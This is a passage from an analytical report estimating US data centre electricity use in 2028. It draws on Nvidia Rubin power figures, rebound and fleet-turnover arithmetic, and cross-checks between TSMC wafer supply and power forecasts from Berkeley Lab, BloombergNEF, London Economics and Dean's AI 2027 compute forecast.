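Rubin's typical power will depend on which setting its owners choose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes 2,300 watts as an increase from an original rating of 1,800, intended to keep Rubin ahead of AMD's MI455X, which should draw about 1,700. Chu and colleagues say instead that both figures are standard settings for the same chip. Nvidia considers the lower setting the most efficient. The higher one raises a rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less.

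Rubin Ultra's original design would probably also have used more power per die than the B300. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* describes a 600 kW rack with 576 GPU dies, or about 1,040 watts per die. That figure includes CPUs and switches, so the GPU dies alone would have drawn less, though probably still more than 700 watts. Nvidia has reportedly delayed the rack until 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), so it will have little effect on that year's electricity use.

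A rough calculation shows how much Rubin's higher power could matter in 2028:

1. If server shipments grow steadily from 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030, about half of the accelerated servers running in 2028 will have shipped in 2027 or 2028.
2. About 58% of the accelerators in those servers will be advanced GPUs. This assumes that GPUs are 73% of accelerators and that 80% of GPUs are advanced, as Smith and colleagues expect for 2030.
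3. If electricity use is proportional to these counts, the newer GPUs account for about 30% of AI servers' 225 TWh, or 67 TWh.
4. Raising that by 29% to 64% adds 19 to 43 TWh, or 25 to 56 TWh with cooling and other overheads.

Data centres would then use about 490 to 520 TWh in 2028 instead of 464, or 11.0% to 11.6% of US electricity instead of 10.5%. The upper figure is probably too high, because many owners will choose the lower setting. The CPUs and memory in each server also won't draw 64% more power just because the GPUs do.

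### The rebound argument

More efficient chips can make computation cheaper, so people may use more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect, and if it is large enough, total electricity use rises. Suppose computation per joule doubles. Electricity use then falls by 30% if the amount of computation grows by 40%, stays the same if it doubles, and rises by 50% if it triples.

Demand for computation has recently grown much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train the most advanced models has been doubling every year. If computation per joule also rises 40% a year, the computation used in training runs of the same length would grow 2.8-fold annually. The record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Smith and colleagues also conclude that growing demand has more than offset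 efficiency gains.

Each task is also using more tokens. Nvidia says that AI agents use up to 15 times as many as traditional AI applications. At the Hot Chips conference, it said that typical inputs are growing from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000. Nvidia benefits if buyers believe these figures, but large increases are plausible because agents reread long histories of their own work.

This growth is consistent with a rebound but doesn't prove one, because better models attract users even when prices don't change. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computation. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour. Nvidia says a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kW per GPU, including its share of the data centre's other power use. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 20 cents an hour per GPU,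 about 6% of the total. Doubling computation per joule, with no other change, would lower the cost of the same work by less than 3%.

A price-driven rebound therefore has to come mainly from getting more computation out of each expensive chip, which Rubin offers. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that its tokens cost about two-thirds as much as those from the older Blackwell rack at low speeds and one-third as much at higher speeds.

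During a shortage, use can grow without a fall in price. A company that is turning customers away because it lacks accelerators can serve some of them as soon as its chips or software improve. Efficiency gains are therefore unlikely to save much electricity until the shortage ends.

### How quickly new chips change the fleet

Even if demand stopped growing, new chips would lower electricity use only as their share of the fleet grew. If servers last five years and shipments grow steadily, as assumed above, servers shipped in 2028 make up 28% of those running that year, and servers shipped in 2027 and 2028 together make up 51%.

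Suppose each new server draws the same power as an old one but does twice the computation. If these servers first ship in 2028, the fleet's computation per joule rises by 28%, so a fixed amount of computation needs 22% less electricity. If they first ship in 2027, the saving is 34%, and it would reach 50% only if the whole fleet were replaced.

The fleet's efficiency also lags when chips improve steadily. If each year's chips are 40% more efficient than the last, the 2028 fleet averages 64% of the newest chips' computation per joule, which puts it about 16 months behind them. Rubin can make a substantial difference by 2028 because it entered full production in 2026, but a chip that first ships late in 2028 can't.

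### Software savings and saturated demand

Software improvements can take effect much sooner, because a company can install them on machines it already owns. If software doubled useful output per unit of computation in a year when users wanted only 50% more tokens, the computation needed would fall by a quarter. Blackwell's improvement since 2025 makes a doubling within a year plausible, at least for a new generation of chips with immature software. Rubin's software has similar room to improve. For example, one of its new features stores a model's weights at about 3 bits each, so the chip reads less data from memory.

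But a fall in computation wouldn't lower electricity use by the same proportion, because idle accelerators still draw power. Leaving every inference server idle throughout 2028 would save only the 58 TWh calculated earlier. Larger savings would require owners to switch machines off or buy fewer new ones.

Operators would probably switch off the oldest machines first. Servers shipped in 2024 and 2025 make up about 30% of the accelerated servers running in 2028. Retiring all of them early would save at most about 90 TWh, including cooling, and probably less because older servers tend to draw less power. The full 90 TWh saving would cut data centres' electricity use from 464 TWh to about 375 TWh, or 8.6% of US electricity.

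A fall in AI's electricity use before 2028 is possible but unlikely. Demand would have to saturate early enough for companies to start cutting orders by about 2027, and TSMC still expects a shortage that year. Koomey and his co-authors are right that forecasters could underestimate future efficiency, and the software results show how quickly it can improve. Slower growth is more plausible than a fall, and it would lower the wafer share first, because existing machines would keep running.

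## Checking the power and wafer estimates against each other

If AI gets about 60% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2028, the resulting accelerators could fill at least 31 GW of new US data centres, about one and a half times the new capacity implied by Berkeley Lab's electricity forecast for that year. The 31 GW figure is based on only about six working accelerators per wafer. Better yields would raise it to 54 GW, more than the United States could plausibly power. The wafer estimate and the electricity forecast can both be roughly right only if yields stay low and some of the accelerators go abroad or arrive late.

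### From wafers to gigawatts

One formula connects the two estimates:

new US capacity a year = AI wafers × working accelerators per wafer × power per accelerator × US share of installations

Power per accelerator means the peak power a data centre must supply for each accelerator, including its share of the server, network and cooling. If each wafer yields six accelerators, a million wafers yield 6 million. At 2.5 kW each, these need 15 GW, and if 60% of them are in the United States, the country needs 9 GW of new capacity.

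The formula leaves out the capacity that old servers free when they retire. If servers last five years, those retiring in 2028 shipped in 2023, when shipments were much smaller, so the omission makes little difference.

### Accelerators per wafer

Chiam and colleagues calculate that the 109,000 N3 wafers in their smartphone example would give about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. That is about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer.

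An estimate based on die area gives many more Rubins. If Rubin's two large dies match the B200's in size and yield, Epoch AI's figures imply 14.9 working Rubins per wafer.

Other chips in the rack could explain part of the difference. Chiam and colleagues don't specify whether the Rubin figure covers host CPUs and network chips. If CPUs add 25% to the silicon per GPU, as assumed earlier, including them lowers the count from 14.9 to 11.9. To lower it to 6.4, the CPUs and network chips would have to use 1.3 times as much silicon as the GPUs, which isn't plausible.

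Low yields could explain the rest. With both yields at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges for the B200, a wafer gives only 8 GPUs. Adding 25% to the wafer area per GPU to account for CPUs lowers that to 6.4. So the SemiAnalysis figure makes sense if it includes the CPUs and assumes poor yields for a new chip.

TSMC will have been making Rubin for about two years by 2028, so yields should have improved. The calculations below therefore use two counts, 6.4 and 11.2 Rubins per AI wafer. The higher count is 14.9 Rubins per wafer, reduced to allow a third more silicon for CPUs and network chips.

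### Power per accelerator and the US share

Nvidia's figures imply 2.5 kW of data centre capacity per Rubin. A Rubin alone draws 2.3 kW at full power, so Nvidia is probably assuming the lower power setting, or that the GPUs won't all peak at the same time. Dean (2025) expected about 3.3 kW in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress.

At 2.5 kW per Rubin, each AI wafer needs 16 or 28 kW of data centre capacity, depending on how many Rubins it yields. A wafer of 13.7 Google TPUs needs a similar amount, at most about 18 kW, because Berkeley Lab's figures imply a maximum of about 1.3 kW per custom accelerator with cooling. The split between Nvidia and Google therefore affects this estimate less than the yield does.

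Estimates of the US share range from under half to more than four fifths. The US and world totals in BloombergNEF's chip-sales scenario imply a share of 64%. *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the same share for 2033.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) puts the US share of chip demand slightly below 50%. It cites the US share of the world's data centre capacity in 2024, which was 43% (42 of 97 GW), and US customers' share of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which was 47%, up from 31% two years earlier. But the capacity figure includes data centres that do no AI work, and a customer's location in Nvidia's accounts may not be where the chips run.

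Dean expected the United States to have 50 GW (83%) of the 60 GW that AI would use worldwide at the end of 2027. He also expected US companies to own about 87% of AI compute, so he seems to have assumed that they would run nearly all of it in the US. The 83% is probably too high, because the large cloud companies also run accelerators abroad. BloombergNEF's 64% is the best central figure for the US share, since it describes where AI chips will run rather than who buys them.

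### What the wafer scenarios imply for 2028

The table applies the formula to the low, middle and high wafer scenarios for 2028, with 2.5 kW per accelerator and a US share of 64%. All the capacity figures are derived.

| Scenario | AI wafers (millions) | World, 6.4 per wafer (GW) | US, 6.4 per wafer (GW) | World, 11.2 per wafer (GW) | US, 11.2 per wafer (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.7 | 27 | 17 | 48 | 30 |
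| Middle | 3.0 | 48 | 31 | 84 | 54 |
| High | 4.1 | 66 | 42 | 115 | 73 |

Smith and colleagues calculate that an average of 17.4 GW of new interconnection capacity is needed each year from 2024 to 2030. The yearly requirement rises over that period and is about 21 GW in 2028. BloombergNEF's base case adds about 14 GW a year between 2023 and 2033, and its chip-sales scenario adds about 21 GW.

The middle wafer scenario therefore implies 1.5 to 2.6 times as much new capacity as Berkeley Lab's path, and 2 to 4 times as much as BloombergNEF's base case. At 6.4 accelerators per wafer, the low scenario matches Berkeley Lab's path fairly well. But AI already seems to be using about 1.5 million wafers in 2026, so the low scenario would require AI's wafer use to almost stop growing.

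The two methods nearly agree for 2026. At 16 kW per wafer, 1.5 million wafers would fill 15 GW of US capacity, and Berkeley Lab's path needs about 16 GW. Most of that year's Nvidia accelerators are Blackwells rather than Rubins. Recalculating with Epoch AI's yields and Dean's 1.7 kW for a B200 gives 18 GW, which is still close. The forecasts diverge after 2026 because the number of wafers used for AI doubles by 2028 in the middle scenario, while Berkeley Lab's yearly additions grow by only about a third.

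This divergence has a limited effect on the electricity share in 2028, because both forecasts include most of the machines running that year. At 6.4 accelerators per wafer, the wafer estimate adds about 15 GW more than Berkeley Lab's forecast does from 2026 to 2028. At a load factor of 50%, the extra capacity would use 67 TWh a year and raise data centres' share of US electricity from 10.5% to 11.8%. The actual increase would be smaller, because many of the machines added in 2028 would run for only part of that year.

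At 11.2 accelerators per wafer, the implied US electricity use is hard to believe even for 2027. If AI used 2.1 million wafers that year, halfway from 1.5 to 3.0 million at a constant growth rate, the accelerators would fill 38 GW of US data centres and use about 166 TWh a year. The EIA expects total US generation to rise by 56 TWh in 2027. On-site power and late openings could account for some of the 110 TWh gap, but probably not all of it. Either each wafer yields fewer accelerators, or a smaller share of them will run in the United States.

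### Working backwards from accelerator shipments

The formula also works in reverse, without using power per accelerator. Growth at a constant annual percentage rate from 7 million accelerators in 2024 to 19 million in 2030 gives about 13.6 million in 2028. If the mix is the same as Smith and colleagues expect for 2030, about 7.9 million of these are advanced GPUs, 2.0 million are older GPUs and 3.7 million are custom accelerators.

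| Step for 2028 (millions of wafers, derived) | 11.2 per wafer | 6.4 per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced GPUs shipped to the US | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| Older GPUs shipped to the US, with half as much silicon | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All GPUs worldwide, if the US gets 64% | 1.25 | 2.18 |
| Custom accelerators worldwide, at 13.7 per wafer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Total for AI | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of 4.8 million N3, N2 and A16 wafers | 32% | 51% |

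The method would still work if Nvidia changed the number of dies in its GPUs, because IDC counts future advanced GPUs by die area. The total would be lower if the United States took more of the GPUs. If it took 83%, which is Dean's figure, the shipments would need 26% to 41% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers.

Berkeley Lab's forecast therefore implies 1.5 to 2.4 million wafers, compared with 3.0 million in the middle scenario. The difference is surprising, because IDC bases its forecast of high-end accelerators largely on expected die production. But IDC's data date from late 2025. TSMC has since raised its growth plans and added N3 factories, and AI's use of N3 has jumped. IDC forecasts that accelerator shipments will grow only 18% a year, while AI's wafer use grows about 40% a year between 2026 and 2028 in the middle scenario. An updated shipment forecast would probably be higher, unless IDC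 now expects HBM to limit accelerator production.

### What could close the gap

The table changes one assumption at a time in the middle scenario. A result of about 21 GW would match Berkeley Lab's path.

| Change | New US capacity in 2028, 6.4 per wafer (GW, derived) | New US capacity in 2028, 11.2 per wafer (GW, derived) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 54 |
| The US gets 50% of accelerators instead of 64% | 24 | 42 |
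| Accelerators start running half a year after TSMC finishes the wafers | 26 | 45 |
| An HBM shortage limits AI to 2.25 million wafers | 23 | 40 |
| All three of these changes | 16 | 28 |
| Each Rubin needs 3.3 kW instead of 2.5 kW | 41 | 71 |

At 6.4 accelerators per wafer, modest changes would close the gap. A US share of 43% would be enough alone, as would a slightly lower share combined with a few months' delay. Some delay is certain, because accelerators go on sale about ten weeks after TSMC finishes the wafers and then need servers, racks and a powered building. At 11.2 per wafer, the US share would have to fall to about 25% to close the gap alone. All three changes together would still leave 28 GW, a third more than Berkeley Lab's path.

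Lower power per accelerator is an unlikely explanation. At 6.4 accelerators per wafer, the power for each would have to fall to about 1.7 kW, which is Dean's figure for a B200, and Rubin needs considerably more. Berkeley Lab's model treats future GPUs as B300s, which is one reason its path needs less capacity.

Changing the load factor has little effect on the ratio between the two forecasts, because it affects both. Berkeley Lab's load factor of 50% is higher than the 38% of rated power that its AI servers average, so the connections couldn't supply every AI server at full power. Sizing them for full power would raise Berkeley Lab's path from 21 to about 27 GW a year. It would also raise the wafer estimate from 31 to 41 GW, because each Rubin would need something like Dean's 3.3 kW. The wafer estimate is about 1.5 times Berkeley Lab's path in both cases.

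#### Chips waiting for power

Accelerators could also sit in warehouses until data centres are ready. If the United States received enough accelerators for 31 GW but added only the 14 GW in BloombergNEF's base case, about 6.5 million Rubins would be idle, a third of the year's world production. At Ibarra and colleagues' $3.57 an hour per GPU, leaving them idle for a year would cost about $190 billion, excluding electricity. Buyers might accept this for a few months, but they would soon cut their orders or send the chips to other countries, so stored chips can explain a gap in one year but not a lasting one.

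Companies would have good reason to find more power first. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that grid constraints are delaying projects in the United States and Europe, and that developers are planning their own gas plants in response. Even if the grid matched its record of 10 GW a year, adding 31 GW in a year would require 21 GW of on-site generation.

Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for US data centres, but BloombergNEF could find target opening dates for only about 69 GW (56%). Those plants would cover 21 GW a year for a little over three years if developers built all of them on time. BloombergNEF doubts that there is enough credible gas capacity even for its chip-sales scenario, unless the grid connects data centres much faster. This makes 31 GW in 2028 difficult and 54 GW close to impossible.

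BloombergNEF lists faster replacement of old chips as one way to close the 63 GW gap between its two forecasts. A company can put Rubins in a building that held H100s without a new grid connection. At a load factor of 50%, retiring every accelerated server shipped in 2024 and 2025 would free about 20 GW of connections by 2028. But companies can free that capacity only once, and they are unlikely to retire working accelerators while compute is scarce.

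US data centres will probably add more in 2028 than the 21 GW Berkeley Lab forecasts, because its shipment data are old, but less than the other forecast of 31 GW, because power and memory are limited.

### London Economics' test in 2025

London Economics International's July 2025 test led to the opposite conclusion, that the world would make too few chips for the data centres in US power forecasts. The consultancy worked in four steps:

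1. It added up data centre forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of US generating capacity. Demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW.
2. It estimated that data centres need about 1.5 kW for each AI chip sold in 2025, rising to 1.75 kW in 2030.
3. It divided the yearly growth in demand by the power per chip, which gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
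4. It estimated the world's supply of AI chips, starting from 3.85 million in 2023 and reaching 7.9 million in 2030. The chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW, so the US forecasts would need 90% of them.

The consultancy deliberately made several assumptions that favoured the forecasts. It used the low case when a forecaster published more than one, and it left out the 23% of the country without data. Scaling the 57 GW up to the whole country would give 74 GW, more than the consultancy's estimate of world supply.

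But its supply estimate was far too low. Its baseline included only GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, leaving out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators. More importantly, it assumed that AI chip production would grow at the rates forecast for the whole semiconductor industry, which averaged 10.7% a year. That is still a reasonable rate for the industry. According to the Taipei Times (2026), TSMC expects world chip revenue to exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and reach $1.5 trillion in 2030, which implies growth of at most 10.7% a year. But by TSMC's figures, wafer volume for AI accelerators is growing by about 80% a year.

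TSMC's later plans reverse the result. At 16 kW per wafer, the AI wafers made from 2026 to 2028 alone would fill 106 GW of data centres worldwide in the middle scenario. The 57 GW that London Economics International tested would need 54% of the accelerators from those three years, less than the 64% that BloombergNEF expects the United States to get. A chip shortage is therefore no longer a good reason to reject those forecasts.

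The test can still rule out the most extreme numbers. If AI's wafer use stayed at its 2028 level in 2029 and 2030, accelerators made from 2026 to 2030 would use about 200 GW worldwide. The 90 GW of new US load that utilities forecast by 2030 would require 45% of those accelerators, which is possible. The 177 GW of connections that customers want in Texas would require nearly 90% if they all opened by 2030.

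### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast is one of the few to cover both power and wafers. He expected AI worldwide to need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and about 60 GW at the end of 2027. He expected 50 GW of that 60 GW to be in the United States, equal to around 3.5% of US generating capacity. AI's share of electricity would be higher, because power plants on average run well below their capacity. At a load factor of 50%, 50 GW would use 219 TWh a year, or 5% of the US consumption EIA expects in 2027. This is reasonably close to the 6% to 7% for 2028 derived from Berkeley Lab's forecast.

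Dean estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023. He thought they would need no more than about 40% of that output in 2027, even if accelerator production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. He therefore considered a wafer shortage before 2028 very unlikely and expected packaging and HBM to limit growth to 65% a year.

He was right about 2025, when the four largest chip designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter and 97% of HBM in the fourth, according to Epoch AI. But the wafer shortage he expected to slow growth after 2027 had arrived by early 2026. Even though TSMC has expanded, AI already uses about a third of its N3 and N5 wafers in 2026, and that share could pass 40% in 2027.

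Dean underestimated how much silicon AI would use. He expected 9 million H100-sized chips in 2025, which would take about 300,000 wafers at Epoch AI's yields for the B200. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 380,000 wafers that year. He expected 16 million chips in 2026, or about 540,000 wafers, which is roughly half the number that AI accelerators now seem to be using.

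He overestimated how much computation each new chip would do. He expected Rubin to do 6 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and it does about 4 quadrillion. The two errors partly cancel in his total for computation. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a review of its own scenario, rates compute growth as mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

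The errors don't cancel for power, because extra silicon uses electricity even if it does less computation than Dean expected. Adding the formula's 24 GW for 2026 and 34 GW for 2027 to his 15 GW for 2025 gives 73 GW worldwide, about a fifth more than he forecast.
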